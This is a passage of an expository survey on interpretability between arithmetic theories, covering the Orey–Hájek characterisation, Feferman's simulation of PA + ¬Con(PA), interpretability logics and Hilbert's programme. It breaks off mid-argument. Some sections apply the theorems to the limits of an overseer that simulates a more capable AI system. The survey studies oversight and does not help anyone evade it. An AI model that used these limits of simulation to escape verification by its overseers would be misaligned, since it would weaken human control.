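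Altering PA's list of axioms in this way gives PA\*, which PA proves consistent even though PA\* has the same axioms as PA. *Feferman Interpretability* (Joosten, Mikec and Visser, 2024) explains why this doesn't contradict Gödel. His second theorem applies when a program can confirm that a sentence meets the description of the axioms, but the altered description makes a universal claim about each axiom, that no contradiction follows from the axioms up to that point. PA also cannot prove that PA\* includes all of PA's axioms, since it would then prove Con(PA).

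This suggests that an overseer that receives a system's proof of its own consistency would have to examine how the proof describes the system's axioms. Checking the description against individual sentences would not be enough, because PA correctly determines, for any particular sentence, whether it is on the altered list.

### The Orey–Hájek characterisation

Let T and U be consistent theories that extend PA in the language of arithmetic and have axioms a program can recognise. The Orey–Hájek characterisation, named after Orey and Petr Hájek, states that the following are equivalent:

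- T interprets U;
- T proves Con(U|k) for every k;
- T proves every universal claim that U proves.

Cheng (2021), in *Finding the Limit of Incompleteness II*, lists two more equivalent conditions. One is that T interprets every finite part of U, possibly with a different translation for each part. The other is that every structure satisfying T's axioms is, up to relabelling, the beginning of a structure satisfying U's axioms.

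By Orey's theorem, if T proves each finite part of U consistent, then T can simulate U. If T can simulate U, then T proves all of U's universal claims, because T has full induction and the simulated numbers therefore begin with an exact copy of T's own. If T proves all of U's universal claims, then it proves each finite part of U consistent, because U is reflexive and so proves the universal claim Con(U|k) for every k.

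These three steps establish the equivalence, but Joosten also gives a direct argument from consistency to universal claims, which shows why universal claims matter. If U proves a universal claim P, then for large enough k, U|k contains the axioms used in that proof and some basic arithmetic. T proves that U|k is consistent, so the earlier argument that a consistent theory is reliable about universal claims can be carried out in T for U|k, and T proves P.

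We can also argue directly from simulation to consistency. If U|k proved a contradiction, the interpretation would convert it into a contradiction in T. The conversion would use only finitely many axioms of T, since U|k has only finitely many axioms to translate. T is reflexive, so it proves that these axioms are consistent, and hence that U|k is too.

Orey's characterisation simplifies the question of whether a simulation exists. By definition, T interprets U if there is a translation such that, for every axiom of U, there is a proof in T of the translated axiom. With the characterisation, it is enough to show that, for every k, there is a proof in T of Con(U|k), without searching for a translation. *Interpretability in PRA* (2020) describes this as a reduction in logical complexity from three alternating quantifiers to two.

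The equivalences can fail for theories that don't extend PA. Joosten compares two weaker theories, primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) and IΣ₁. PRA is a theory of the functions computable using only loops whose length is fixed in advance. IΣ₁ is the part of PA that allows induction only for properties stated as existence claims. IΣ₁ has finitely many axioms, so one of its finite parts is the whole theory. PRA cannot prove this part consistent, since IΣ₁ would then prove its own consistency. PRA is reflexive, and the direct argument from simulation to consistency applies to it, so PRA cannot simulate IΣ₁ even though it proves every universal claim that IΣ₁ proves.

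The other direction fails for Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB), which proves Con(ZF) for a smaller system of numbers but not for its usual ones. Using the smaller system, GB interprets Robinson's arithmetic Q together with Con(ZF), so it simulates a theory with a universal claim that GB doesn't prove about its usual numbers. The argument from simulation to universal claims fails here because GB lacks full induction. Friedman found a different characterisation for theories that, like GB, have finitely many axioms.

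### Simulating a theory with a false axiom

In 1960 Feferman published a proof that PA interprets PA + ¬Con(PA). There is now a shorter argument, which considers two cases.

Suppose first that PA is consistent. Then PA + ¬Con(PA) is also consistent. If it weren't, PA would prove Con(PA), and by Gödel's second theorem PA would be inconsistent. PA can formalise this reasoning:

PA ⊢ Con(PA) → Con(PA + ¬Con(PA)).

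By the completeness theorem, PA + Con(PA) therefore has an interpretation H of PA + ¬Con(PA), which Henkin's construction supplies.

Now suppose PA is inconsistent. Then ¬Con(PA) is already true of the numbers, so the translation that leaves every sentence unchanged interprets PA + ¬Con(PA).

PA cannot prove which case holds, but it can combine the two translations into one. The domain formula of the combined translation is

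(Con(PA) ∧ δ_H(x)) ∨ (¬Con(PA) ∧ x = x),

where δ_H is the domain formula of H. The translations of the basic relations combine in the same way. PA proves the translated axioms in both cases, so it proves them outright. Since PA is in fact consistent, the combined translation in reality agrees with H. PA needs the other case only because it cannot rule it out.

Feferman's original proof used the altered list of axioms instead of two cases. Per Lindström told him about the two-case proof in 1996, and Feferman writes that if it had occurred to him, he might never have invented the altered lists, which became a standard tool. The two-case proof is also more general, because it does not require the theory to be reflexive. For example, GB has finitely many axioms and so is not reflexive, but it interprets GB + ¬Con(GB) by the same proof.

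The Orey–Hájek characterisation implies that adding ¬Con(PA) to PA yields no new universal claims. Joosten proves this directly from Löb's theorem. Suppose PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a universal claim P, so that PA proves ¬Con(PA) → P. To see that PA then also proves □P → P, assume □P and suppose that P is false. Then ¬P is a true existence claim, so PA proves it, and PA is inconsistent because it proves both P and ¬P. But ¬Con(PA) implies P, which contradicts the supposition that P is false. Since PA proves □P → P, it proves P by Löb's theorem. The false axiom does add existence claims and more complicated statements to PA's theorems.

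Visser (2026) carries the idea much further in *Self-Interpretations and Krajíček-Theories*. He starts with a theory with finitely many axioms and considers every way it can interpret the weak arithmetic S¹₂. For each interpretation, he adds an axiom stating that one of the simulated numbers codes a proof of a contradiction from the original theory. The original theory can simulate itself together with any finite number of the new axioms. So if the original theory is consistent, the enlarged theory is too, since a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. Yet the enlarged theory proves its own inconsistency under every interpretation it has of S¹₂.

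One can infer from this example that an overseer cannot always make a mistaken system's claims true by reinterpreting its words. If the system reasoned in one of these enlarged theories, it would affirm its own inconsistency under any definition of "number" in its own language for which the numbers obeyed S¹₂.

### Why a theory cannot simulate its own consistency

By the characterisation, PA does not interpret PA + Con(PA), because Con(PA) is a universal claim that PA does not prove. PA + Con(PA) can simulate PA but cannot be simulated by it. The same holds for T + Con(T) and T if T is a consistent extension of PA in the same language and a program can recognise T's axioms. Adding consistency statements repeatedly thus gives a sequence of ever stronger theories.

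A more general result applies to theories in any language. In *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, Visser (2026) gives it as his preferred version of Gödel's second theorem. If a program can recognise the axioms of a theory U, and U interprets S¹₂ + Con(U), then U is inconsistent. In the usual version, a consistent U cannot prove its own consistency as a statement about its ordinary numbers. This version extends that to any other choice of numbers that obeys S¹₂.

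The proof adapts Gödel's original argument. Suppose K is an interpretation of S¹₂ + Con(U) in U. Let □A now stand for K(Prov_U(⌜A⌝)), which states that one of the simulated numbers codes a proof of A in U. Löb's three conditions still hold:

1. If U proves A, then Prov_U(⌜A⌝) is a true existence claim. S¹₂ proves it, so U proves its translation, □A.
2. S¹₂ proves that U can combine a proof of an implication with a proof of its premise. U proves the translation of this fact.
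3. S¹₂ proves that if U proves A, then S¹₂ proves Prov_U(⌜A⌝). It also proves that K would convert that proof into a proof of □A in U. Translating both facts gives U ⊢ □A → □□A.

Gödel's second theorem follows from these conditions, so a consistent U cannot prove ¬□(0 = 1). But ¬□(0 = 1) is the translation of Con(U), which U proves by assumption. U is therefore inconsistent.

Pavel Pudlák strengthened the result in 1985 by replacing S¹₂ with Q, which has no induction. He showed that Q can define a cut of its numbers that obeys S¹₂. Con(U) is a universal claim, so if it holds for all the numbers, it also holds for those in the cut. Any theory that interprets Q + Con(U) therefore also interprets S¹₂ + Con(U), so a consistent U cannot interpret Q + Con(U). GB, for example, proves Con(ZF) for one of its systems of numbers, but if it is consistent, it cannot prove Con(GB) for any system that obeys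 Q.

Georg Kreisel objected to applying Gödel's theorem to theories as weak as Q. He argued that because Q cannot prove that addition is commutative, the usual formula Con(Q) doesn't express consistency when one works in Q. Visser replies that the formula can keep its ordinary meaning, as a statement about the natural numbers, whatever theory one uses to reason about it. Mathematicians do the same when they ask whether a theorem is provable without the axiom of choice. The objection also has less force against Pudlák's result, whose proof moves the formula to numbers that obey S¹₂, where Löb's conditions hold.

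The result can fail for theories weaker than Q. The theory R consists mainly of separate facts about particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 ≠ 3. Cheng cites a theorem of Visser's that R interprets a theory exactly when each finite part of that theory is true in some finite structure. If Con(R) is written suitably, R + Con(R) meets this condition, so R can simulate itself together with its own consistency. However, the statement that no number codes a contradiction is far weaker in a finite structure than in the natural numbers.

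### Consequences for oversight

The following consequences are inferences from these theorems. Suppose that an overseer and a system both reason in consistent theories that extend PA in the language of arithmetic. If the overseer can simulate the system, it can already prove every universal claim that the system proves, so simulation cannot give it any new ones. Many safety properties are universal claims, for instance "this program never deletes a file without permission". Simulation could still save the overseer a lot of work. Given the system's proof of a universal claim P, the overseer could translate it into its own proof of K(P), add a proof of K(P) → P, and so prove P in a way it might never have found.

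A single new universal claim is enough to make simulation impossible. For example, a system reasoning in ZF proves Con(PA), which an overseer reasoning in PA does not prove, so no translation will work. This failure is not evidence against the system, since the new claim may be true. If being more capable means being able to prove more "this never happens" claims, then such an overseer cannot simulate the systems it most needs help with.

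The overseer can remove the obstacle by adding Con(U|k) to PA as an axiom for every k. The result is the weakest extension of PA that can simulate U, in the sense that every other extension that simulates U can also simulate this one. The new axioms commit the overseer to U's consistency but not to the truth of U's own axioms. An overseer can also simulate two systems, A and B, that may contradict each other. Cheng describes how to combine two theories by adding Con(A|k) and Con(B|k) to a base theory for every k. With PA as the base, this gives the weakest extension of PA that can simulate both systems, and the overseer does not have to decide which of them is right.

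A successful simulation also would not show that a system's conclusions are true, since an overseer that reasons in PA can simulate a system that reasons in PA + ¬Con(PA). If a system reports that a computation will finish or that a search will succeed, the overseer's ability to simulate the system is no reason to believe the report.

An overseer without full induction might be able to simulate systems whose universal claims it does not prove, as GB does with Q + Con(ZF). The argument that an overseer already proves the universal claims of a system it simulates needs induction for a property defined by the simulation, that of being a number with a counterpart among the simulated numbers. An overseer that accepts induction only for a fixed set of simpler properties may be unable to carry out this argument.

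## The general laws of simulation: interpretability logic

Some facts about simulation hold for any choice of theories. For instance, if T simulates U and U simulates V, then T simulates V. Interpretability logic is the study of such general laws. Visser introduced it in the 1980s, building on work by Franco Montagna and Vítězslav Švejdar. The laws differ between kinds of theory, and one difference is whether a reasoner that can simulate another can also prove that it can.

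### The language

Take a base theory T that contains some arithmetic and has axioms a program can recognise. The letters A, B and C stand for sentences of T's language, each of which can serve as an extra axiom. The main symbols are:

- □A, which means that T proves A;
- ◇A, which means that T + A is consistent, and which abbreviates ¬□¬A, because T + A is consistent exactly when T does not refute A;
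- A ▷ B, which means that T + A interprets T + B.

The symbol ⊤ stands for a trivial truth and ⊥ for a contradiction, so ◇⊤ is Con(T) and □⊥ is ¬Con(T). Every formula expresses a sentence of arithmetic, so the symbols can be nested. For example, □(A ▷ B) means that T proves that T + A interprets T + B. The symbol ▷ takes precedence over →, so A ▷ B → C means (A ▷ B) → C.

A formula is a law of T if T proves it no matter which sentences its letters stand for. The laws therefore describe what T can prove about simulation, which may not include everything that is true about it.

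This notation compares only theories that each add one sentence to the same base theory, so it cannot express that ZF interprets PA. Joosten and Visser accept the restriction because the language can still express Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the core of the completeness theorem.

In 1976, Robert Solovay found all the laws for formulas without ▷. They follow from Löb's three conditions and a formal version of Löb's theorem, □(□A → A) → □A. The same laws hold for every sound theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, as Icard and Joosten explain in *Provability and Interpretability Logics with Restricted Realizations* (2012). Once the language includes ▷, different theories can have different laws.

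### The basic logic IL

The logic IL adds five axioms about ▷ to Solovay's laws.

| Axiom | Plain reading | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| J1: □(A → B) → A ▷ B | If T proves that A implies B, then T + A simulates T + B | Translate every sentence as itself |
| J2: (A ▷ B) ∧ (B ▷ C) → A ▷ C | A simulation of a simulation is a simulation | Apply one translation after the other |
| J3: (A ▷ C) ∧ (B ▷ C) → (A ∨ B) ▷ C | If A and B each allow a simulation of T + C, so does "A or B" | Use A's translation if A holds, and B's if it does not |
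| J4: A ▷ B → (◇A → ◇B) | If T + A simulates T + B and is consistent, T + B is consistent | The translation would turn a contradiction in T + B into one in T + A |
| J5: ◇A ▷ A | T plus the statement that T + A is consistent simulates T + A | Henkin's construction builds the simulation |

J5 requires the simulating theory to have an axiom stating that T + A is consistent. It is not enough that T + A is in fact consistent. For example, PA + Con(PA) is consistent, but PA cannot simulate it.

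J4 and J5 also give a new proof of Löb's third condition. Applying J4 to ◇A ▷ A gives ◇◇A → ◇A, which is equivalent to □¬A → □□¬A.

IL is strong enough to prove a general form of Feferman's result that PA can simulate PA + ¬Con(PA):

A ▷ (A ∧ □¬A).

In words, T + A can simulate T + A together with the statement that T refutes A. The proof, which Goris and Joosten give in *Modal Matters in Interpretability Logics* (2008), has three steps:

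1. Löb's theorem for ¬A is equivalent to ◇A → ◇(A ∧ □¬A). This is Gödel's second theorem for T + A: if the theory is consistent, it remains so when one adds the statement that it is inconsistent.
2. J1 turns this implication into ◇A ▷ ◇(A ∧ □¬A). J5 gives ◇(A ∧ □¬A) ▷ (A ∧ □¬A), and J2 joins the two to give ◇A ▷ (A ∧ □¬A).
3. If A holds, then either □¬A holds as well, and A ∧ □¬A is already true, or ◇A holds, and the second step supplies a simulation. J3 combines the two cases.

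Setting A to ⊤ gives ⊤ ▷ □⊥, which means that T interprets T + ¬Con(T). The derivation is the two-case proof of Feferman's result, rewritten in the language of IL.

### Two kinds of reasoner

IL does not contain all the laws of any theory that logicians have studied. Theories with full induction obey a further law, Montagna's principle M:

A ▷ B → (A ∧ □C) ▷ (B ∧ □C).

Suppose that T + A simulates T + B by a translation K, and add to T + A the axiom □C, which says that a proof of C exists. Because T has full induction, the simulated numbers begin with a copy of the simulating theory's own numbers. □C therefore also holds in the simulation, and T + A + □C simulates T + B + □C by the same translation. If the simulating reasoner has established that a proof exists, this remains true in the simulation.

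Adding M to IL gives the logic ILM. Visser conjectured that it contains all the laws of PA. Alessandro Berarducci and Volodya Shavrukov proved this independently around 1990, and the result holds for all reasonable theories with full induction.

Theories with finitely many axioms obey the persistence principle P instead:

A ▷ B → □(A ▷ B).

If a simulation exists, T proves that it exists. When D is the conjunction of T's axioms, A ▷ B is equivalent to the claim that for some translation K, there is a proof in T that A implies K(D ∧ B). This is an existence claim, so if it is true, it can be proved in T by writing out the translation and the proof and checking them.

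ILP is IL with P added. Visser showed that ILP contains all the laws of any finitely axiomatised theory that proves superexponentiation is defined for every number. GB is one such theory. Superexponentiation starts with x and, x times, replaces the current value v with 2^v. Starting from 3, this gives 8, then 256, then 2²⁵⁶. But according to Joosten and Visser, ILP is incomplete for a weaker theory that proves only that ordinary exponentiation is always defined.

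No consistent theory can have both full induction and finitely many axioms, because it would prove its own consistency.

The argument for P fails when a theory has infinitely many axioms, because no single proof covers all their translations. The following example shows this, although it compares two lists of axioms and so lies outside the language of IL. Assume ZF is consistent. Let U be PA plus, for each number n, an extra axiom stating that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. PA can prove each extra axiom by calculation, so it simulates U by translating every sentence as itself.

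PA cannot prove that it simulates U. If it could, then by the reasoning behind J4 it would prove that if PA is consistent, so is U. PA already proves that if U is consistent, so is ZF, since a contradiction in ZF would make one of U's axioms refutable. PA + Con(PA) would therefore prove Con(ZF). But ZF proves everything that PA + Con(PA) proves, so ZF would prove its own consistency.

An overseer may therefore have a translation that works for every proof a system could produce, but be unable to certify this in advance. It could still check the axioms used in each proof as it arrives. An overseer with a simulation of a finitely axiomatised system does not have this problem.

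### A law that both kinds obey

Principle W strengthens any simulation by adding a false-looking statement to what is simulated:

A ▷ B → A ▷ (B ∧ □¬A).

By principle W, if T + A simulates T + B, then T + A also has a simulation of T + B in which some simulated number codes a refutation of A. W is not a theorem of IL, but it follows from either M or P.

Suppose A ▷ B. Substituting ¬A for C in M gives (A ∧ □¬A) ▷ (B ∧ □¬A). IL proves A ▷ (A ∧ □¬A), so A ▷ (B ∧ □¬A) follows by J2.

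The derivation from P, which Joosten and colleagues set out, takes longer. Suppose again that A ▷ B.

1. By P, T proves A ▷ B. By J4, T then proves ◇A → ◇B, and therefore also □¬B → □¬A.
2. If B holds, then either B ∧ □¬A or B ∧ ◇A holds. By J1, J2 and J3, it is enough to show that each of these interprets B ∧ □¬A. The first does so trivially, which leaves B ∧ ◇A.
3. By step 1, ◇A implies ◇B, so (B ∧ ◇A) ▷ ◇B. The proof of Feferman's result in IL included the fact that ◇B ▷ (B ∧ □¬B). By step 1 again, □¬B implies □¬A, so (B ∧ □¬B) ▷ (B ∧ □¬A). J2 joins these into (B ∧ ◇A) ▷ (B ∧ □¬A).

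W gives another proof that a consistent theory cannot simulate its own consistency. Let B be ◇A, the statement that T + A is consistent, and suppose that A ▷ ◇A, meaning that T + A can simulate T + ◇A. By W, A ▷ (◇A ∧ □¬A). But ◇A means ¬□¬A, so T + A interprets a contradiction. By J4, if T + A were consistent, a contradiction would be consistent too. So T + A is inconsistent, which means that T refutes A. Conversely, if T refutes A, then A ▷ ◇A, because an inconsistent theory interprets everything.

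W also holds for reasonable theories that are neither finitely axiomatised nor equipped with full induction. One proof replaces the full copy of T's numbers with a copy of a cut. Joosten and colleagues instead imitate P by changing the list of axioms. Given a translation K, they attach to each axiom of the simulated theory the code of a proof, in the simulating theory, of the axiom's translation, and they drop any axiom that has no such proof. The simulating theory can always prove that it simulates this new theory, because each remaining axiom comes with the code of a proof of its translation. If K is an interpretation, no axiom is dropped and the new theory has the same theorems as the old one, though the simulating theory may be unable to prove that.

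### Checking laws with Veltman frames

To show that a formula does not follow from ILM or ILP, logicians use small diagrams that Frank Veltman devised in answer to questions from Visser. A Veltman frame consists of:

- a set of points, called worlds;
- a relation R between worlds, such that xRy and yRz imply xRz, and no chain of R-steps goes on forever;
- for each world x, a relation S_x between the worlds that x reaches by R. Every such world is related to itself, S_x-steps combine into S_x-steps, and every R-step between these worlds is also an S_x-step.

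It may help to think of a world as a structure that satisfies T's axioms. On this reading, xRy means that y is possible from the standpoint of x, and y S_x z means that y can simulate z. We choose which propositional letters are true at each world, and two rules then settle the formulas built with □ and ▷. The formula □A is true at x if A is true at every world y with xRy. The formula A ▷ B is true at x if, for every world y with xRy where A is true, there is a world z with y S_x z where B is true.

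Dick de Jongh and Veltman proved that IL's theorems are exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every frame, however one assigns the letters. M and P correspond to extra conditions on frames:

- M: if y S_x z and zRu, then yRu.
- P: if xRy, yRz and z S_x u, then z S_y u.

*Provability Models* (2025) notes that ILM's theorems are exactly the formulas true in all finite frames that meet M's condition. A program can therefore decide whether a formula is a law of PA by searching for a proof and for a finite counterexample at the same time.

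A frame with four worlds, x, y, z and u, shows that P does not follow from M. Let xRy, yRz, xRz and xRu. Let z S_x u hold, along with only those other S-steps that the definition requires, which include y S_x z and y S_x u. Let p be true only at z, and q only at u.

The formula p ▷ q is true at x, because z is the only world where p is true, and an S_x-step leads from z to u, where q is true. It is false at y, because y reaches z but not u, so no S_y-step leads to u. Since x reaches y, □(p ▷ q) is false at x, and so is P.

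The frame meets M's condition, which could fail only if an S-step led to a different world from which a further R-step was possible. Here every S-step between different worlds ends at z or u, and no R-step leaves either. ILM therefore does not prove P. By the theorem of Berarducci and Shavrukov, there are sentences A and B for which PA does not prove "if PA + A interprets PA + B, then PA proves that it does".

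A different frame shows that M does not follow from P. Let xRy, xRz, xRu and zRu, and let y S_x z, again with only the other S-steps that the definition requires. P's condition holds because the only two-step path is from x through z to u, and S_x leads from u only to u. Let p be true only at y and q only at z. Then p ▷ q is true at x. The formula □⊥ is true at y, which reaches no worlds, but not at z, which reaches u. So (p ∧ □⊥) ▷ (q ∧ □⊥) is false at x, and M fails. By Visser's theorem, there are sentences A and B for which GB cannot prove that if GB + A simulates GB + B, then GB + A + ¬Con(GB) simulates GB + B + ¬Con(GB).

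### The search for the laws of all reasonable theories

Logicians know much less about theories whose interpretability logic is neither ILM nor ILP. PRA, which has neither finitely many axioms nor full induction, is one example. Icard and Joosten proved that its laws form a proper part of ILM, but nobody had a complete list of them when Joosten and colleagues surveyed the subject in 2024.

The main open problem is to find the laws that hold for every reasonable theory. A reasonable theory must at least prove basic facts about proofs and translations, and S¹₂ is about strong enough to do this. Joosten and Visser leave the exact definition open and propose choosing whichever class of theories gives a beautiful answer. Maarten de Rijke solved the problem for formulas in which ▷ occurs only as ⊤ ▷ A, which concern what the base theory itself can simulate.

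Any law of all reasonable theories must belong to both ILM and ILP. But belonging to both is not enough. Both logics prove

A ▷ ◇B → □(A ▷ ◇B),

and yet Visser showed that some reasonable theory does not obey it. A slightly weaker formula, P₀, does hold for all of them:

A ▷ ◇B → □(A ▷ B).

Logicians have proposed several complete lists, and each has turned out to be too short. The first was IL with W. It failed when they found that all reasonable theories also obey M₀:

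A ▷ B → (◇A ∧ □C) ▷ (B ∧ □C).

The next list, with both W and M₀, failed because it missed P₀. Visser found P₀ in 1998, when work on a completeness proof for M₀ had stalled. He strengthened M₀'s frame condition to see whether that would make the proof easier, and the formula that matched the new condition turned out to hold in arithmetic.

In 2000 Joosten and Visser conjectured that W, M₀ and P₀ together were enough. Goris and Joosten (2011), in *A New Principle in the Interpretability Logic of all Reasonable Arithmetical Theories*, refuted this with a principle they called R:

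A ▷ B → ¬(A ▷ ¬C) ▷ (B ∧ □C).

Suppose that T + A cannot simulate T + ¬C. Then, for any given cut, T + A is consistent with the existence of a proof of C whose code lies in that cut. Otherwise T + A would prove that the cut contains no such proof, and Henkin's construction, carried out in the cut, would give a simulation of T + ¬C. When T + A simulates T + B, the simulated numbers begin with a copy of some cut, so a proof of C whose code lies in that cut is copied to a proof of C in the simulation.

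R was only the beginning. In *Two series of formalized interpretability principles for weak systems of arithmetic* (2019), Goris and Joosten presented two infinite series of principles and proved that every theory extending S¹₂ obeys them. One series starts with R, and each member implies the one before. Its second member is

A ▷ B → (¬(A ▷ ¬C) ∧ (E ▷ ◇D)) ▷ (B ∧ □C ∧ (E ▷ D)).

Setting D to ⊤ and E to ◇⊤ makes the two new clauses trivial and gives back R. The original proofs for both series used cuts, but Joosten and colleagues later found proofs that use axioms with attached certificates instead.

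Other recent work develops tools for the logics themselves. Horvat, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Uniform interpolation for interpretability logic*, proved that in IL and ILP one can replace any formula with one that omits a chosen letter but has exactly the same consequences among formulas without that letter. Their method uses proofs that may loop back on themselves. *Relational Semantics for Flat Heyting-Lewis Logic* (2026) introduces a different kind of frame that could lead to completeness results for logics weaker than ILM and ILP.

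Frames have also guided the search for new laws. A common method is to look for a condition that holds in all frames for ILM and all frames for ILP, find the formula that corresponds to it, and then test that formula in arithmetic. *Ultrafilter Extensions for Veltman Semantics* (Frigola González, Joosten and colleagues, 2026) presents a natural condition for which this method fails. This "pencil" condition is that if xRy, y S_x z, zRu, yRv and v S_x u, then yRu. It holds in ILM frames because M's condition gives yRu from y S_x z and zRu. It holds in ILP frames because P's condition gives v S_y u from xRy, yRv and v S_x u, and S_y relates only worlds that y reaches, so yRu.

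No formula of interpretability logic corresponds to the pencil condition. Frigola González and colleagues prove this with two frames that differ in a single S-step. The first frame meets the condition and the second violates it, but any formula that fails in the second also fails in the first. In March 2026 they still described finding the laws shared by all reasonable theories as a long-standing open problem.

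## Proving a reasoner consistent without simulating it

In the 1890s David Hilbert worked on the axioms of geometry. Interpreting them in the real plane shows that geometry is consistent if the theory of the real numbers is. But nothing seemed more basic than the real numbers, so there was no further theory in which to interpret them. In 1900 Hilbert made a direct proof of their consistency the second of his 23 problems. In response, logicians developed methods that can show that one theory is consistent if another is, even when the first can't be interpreted in the second.

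### Hilbert's programme

Hilbert set out his plan in 1921, partly in answer to L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl, who objected to the way ordinary mathematics reasons about infinite collections. He proposed to write mathematics as a formal theory, so that every proof became a finite list of formulas, and then to prove that no such list ends in a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program* explains that this proof had to use only "finitary" methods, which deal with concrete signs, such as the strokes 1, 11 and 111, and operations that one can carry out on them. A formula about infinite sets is a finite string of signs, so a finitary reasoner can study proofs about infinite sets without accepting that such sets exist.

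Hilbert never said exactly which methods are finitary. William Tait argued in 1981 that they are the methods of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). *From foundations to applications* (Eastaugh, 2026) describes this view as broadly but not universally accepted. Georg Kreisel thought that finitary methods can prove everything PA can.

Richard Zach argues in *Hilbert's "Verunglueckter Beweis," the first epsilon theorem, and consistency proofs* that Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays almost always described their goal as consistency. He objects to commentators, who often describe it as a conservation result, meaning that finitary methods can prove any finitary statement that infinite methods can. In practice, Hilbert and Bernays's method aimed at both, because it tried to convert proofs that use infinite methods into proofs that do not.

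Zach (2026), in *Hilbert’s Program and Infinity*, works through the simplest case. Hilbert replaced "for all" and "there is" with epsilon terms. The term εx A(x) stands for the least number with property A, if any number has it, so "some number has property A" becomes A(εx A(x)). Two kinds of axiom govern the term:

A(t) → A(εx A(x)),

A(t) → εx A(x) ≤ t.

In words, if a number t has the property, then the number that the term stands for has it too, and is no larger than t. Suppose that a proof uses only one epsilon term and ends in a numerical statement F, such as 7 + 5 = 12. The following procedure removes the term:

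1. Write 0 for the term throughout the proof. The axioms about the term become numerical statements, which one can check by calculation. If they are all true, stop.
2. If one is false, it must have the form A(t) → A(0), where A(t) is true and A(0) is false. Calculate the value k of t, and test 1, 2 and so on up to k to find the least number n that has the property.
3. Return to the original proof and write n for the term. Every axiom of the form A(t) → A(n) is true because n has the property, and every axiom of the form A(t) → n ≤ t is true because no smaller number has it.

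The result is a proof of F from true numerical statements. Such a proof cannot end in 0 = 1, so the original proof could not have either. Unlike an interpretation, which uses one translation for all proofs, this procedure replaces the epsilon term with a number that depends on the proof.

A proof can contain many epsilon terms, some nested inside others, and correcting the value of one term can make an axiom about another false. Proving arithmetic consistent this way requires showing that the corrections always end.

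### What Gödel's theorem ended and what survived

In 1928 Hilbert believed that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had proved number theory consistent. Gödel announced his incompleteness theorems two years later. The theories that Hilbert's school wanted to justify could formalise all the finitary methods then in use. If those methods had proved such a theory consistent, the theory would also have proved its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem. Von Neumann soon found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure for correcting epsilon terms.

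After Gödel, a proof that a theory like Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent had to assume something the theory itself could not prove. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936 using a form of induction along ε₀, an ordering longer than that of the natural numbers. PA cannot prove that this induction is valid. James Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, argues that Gentzen's proof explains why arithmetic is consistent, whether or not it would convince someone who doubted that consistency.

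Logicians also continued the programme in a more limited form, by justifying parts of infinite mathematics. A proof-theoretic reduction of a theory U to a theory T is a finitary proof of a conservation result, namely that if U proves a statement in a given class, T proves it too.

One success concerns WKL₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers. Its distinctive axiom, weak König's lemma, states that every infinite tree of finite sequences of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. Some of these trees are computable but have no computable infinite path, so the axiom commits WKL₀ to sets that no program can compute. The axiom is useful in ordinary mathematics, for instance to prove a version of the Heine–Borel theorem in analysis. Yet WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for universal claims, and even for claims such as "this program halts on every input". In 1985 Wilfried Sieg constructed a primitive recursive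 function that converts any WKL₀ proof of such a claim into a PRA proof of the same claim.

By an earlier result, PRA cannot interpret IΣ₁, the part of PA with induction only for existence claims. WKL₀ contains IΣ₁, so PRA cannot simulate WKL₀ either. A finitary reasoner therefore cannot translate WKL₀ as a whole, but it can convert WKL₀'s proofs of universal claims into its own proofs.

### A translation that is not an interpretation

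A proof that U is consistent relative to T is a proof, in some base theory, of

Con(T) → Con(U).

The weaker the base theory, the less one has to accept to use the result. The proof usually describes a procedure that would turn any contradiction in U into one in T. When U has finitely many axioms, an interpretation of U in T always provides such a procedure, but there are other ways to get one.

In the early 1930s Gödel and Gentzen independently found one for arithmetic. It concerns intuitionistic logic, which developed from Brouwer's criticisms and does not include the law of excluded middle, "A or not A". Heyting arithmetic, or HA, has the same axioms as PA but uses intuitionistic logic. The Gödel–Gentzen translation N leaves equations, "and", "not", "if … then" and "for all" as they are, and changes "or" and "there is":

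N(A ∨ B) is ¬(¬N(A) ∧ ¬N(B)),

N(∃x A) is ¬∀x ¬N(A).

Excluded middle, A ∨ ¬A, becomes ¬(¬N(A) ∧ ¬¬N(A)). This means only that two contradictory statements are not both true, which intuitionistic logic can prove. PA's induction axioms become induction axioms of HA. For each translated statement, HA also proves that the statement is true if its negation is false, as the remaining steps of classical logic require. HA therefore proves the translation of every theorem of PA. The translation leaves 0 = 1 unchanged, so if HA is consistent, PA is too. If PA proves that every number passes a given mechanical test, HA proves it too, because HA can prove that each number either passes or fails the test.

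N is not an interpretation in the strict sense, because an interpretation has to translate "or" as "or". If HA is consistent, it has no interpretation of PA. If K were one, HA would prove K(A) ∨ ¬K(A) for every sentence A of arithmetic. But HA proves a statement "B or C" only if it proves B or proves C, so for every A it would prove either K(A) or ¬K(A). A program could then search through HA's proofs to answer every question of arithmetic without contradicting itself or PA's axioms, but Gödel's first theorem shows that no program can do this.

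### GB and ZF

Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) and ZF both use classical logic, and they too have a relative consistency proof without an interpretation. GB describes classes as well as sets. A class is a collection of sets that may be too large to be a set itself, such as the class of all sets. For every property stated by quantifying only over sets, GB has a class of all the sets with that property. This lets GB use a single replacement axiom about all classes, where ZF has infinitely many, one for each property. According to *The Prehistory of the Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic* (2016), Bernays proposed the system in 1937, building on work by von Neumann.

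GB proves no statement about sets that ZF does not prove. Enayat (2025), in *The Mostowski Bridge*, credits this result to Ilse Novak and Andrzej Mostowski. If ZF does not prove a statement A about sets, then by the completeness theorem there is a structure in which ZF's axioms are true and A is false. Novak showed that if we add to this structure, as classes, all the collections of its sets that a formula can define, GB's axioms are true in the enlarged structure. The sets are the same as before, so A is still false, and GB does not prove A.

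Joseph Shoenfield later gave another proof, which uses epsilon terms to convert GB's proofs into ZF's. A weak theory of arithmetic called IΔ₀ + Supexp can formalise it. This theory has induction only for properties whose quantifiers have explicit bounds, together with an axiom that superexponentiation has a value for every number. As a result,

IΔ₀ + Supexp ⊢ Con(ZF) → Con(GB).

The reverse implication is immediate, because GB proves every theorem of ZF.

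ZF nevertheless cannot interpret GB if ZF is consistent. Suppose that it could:

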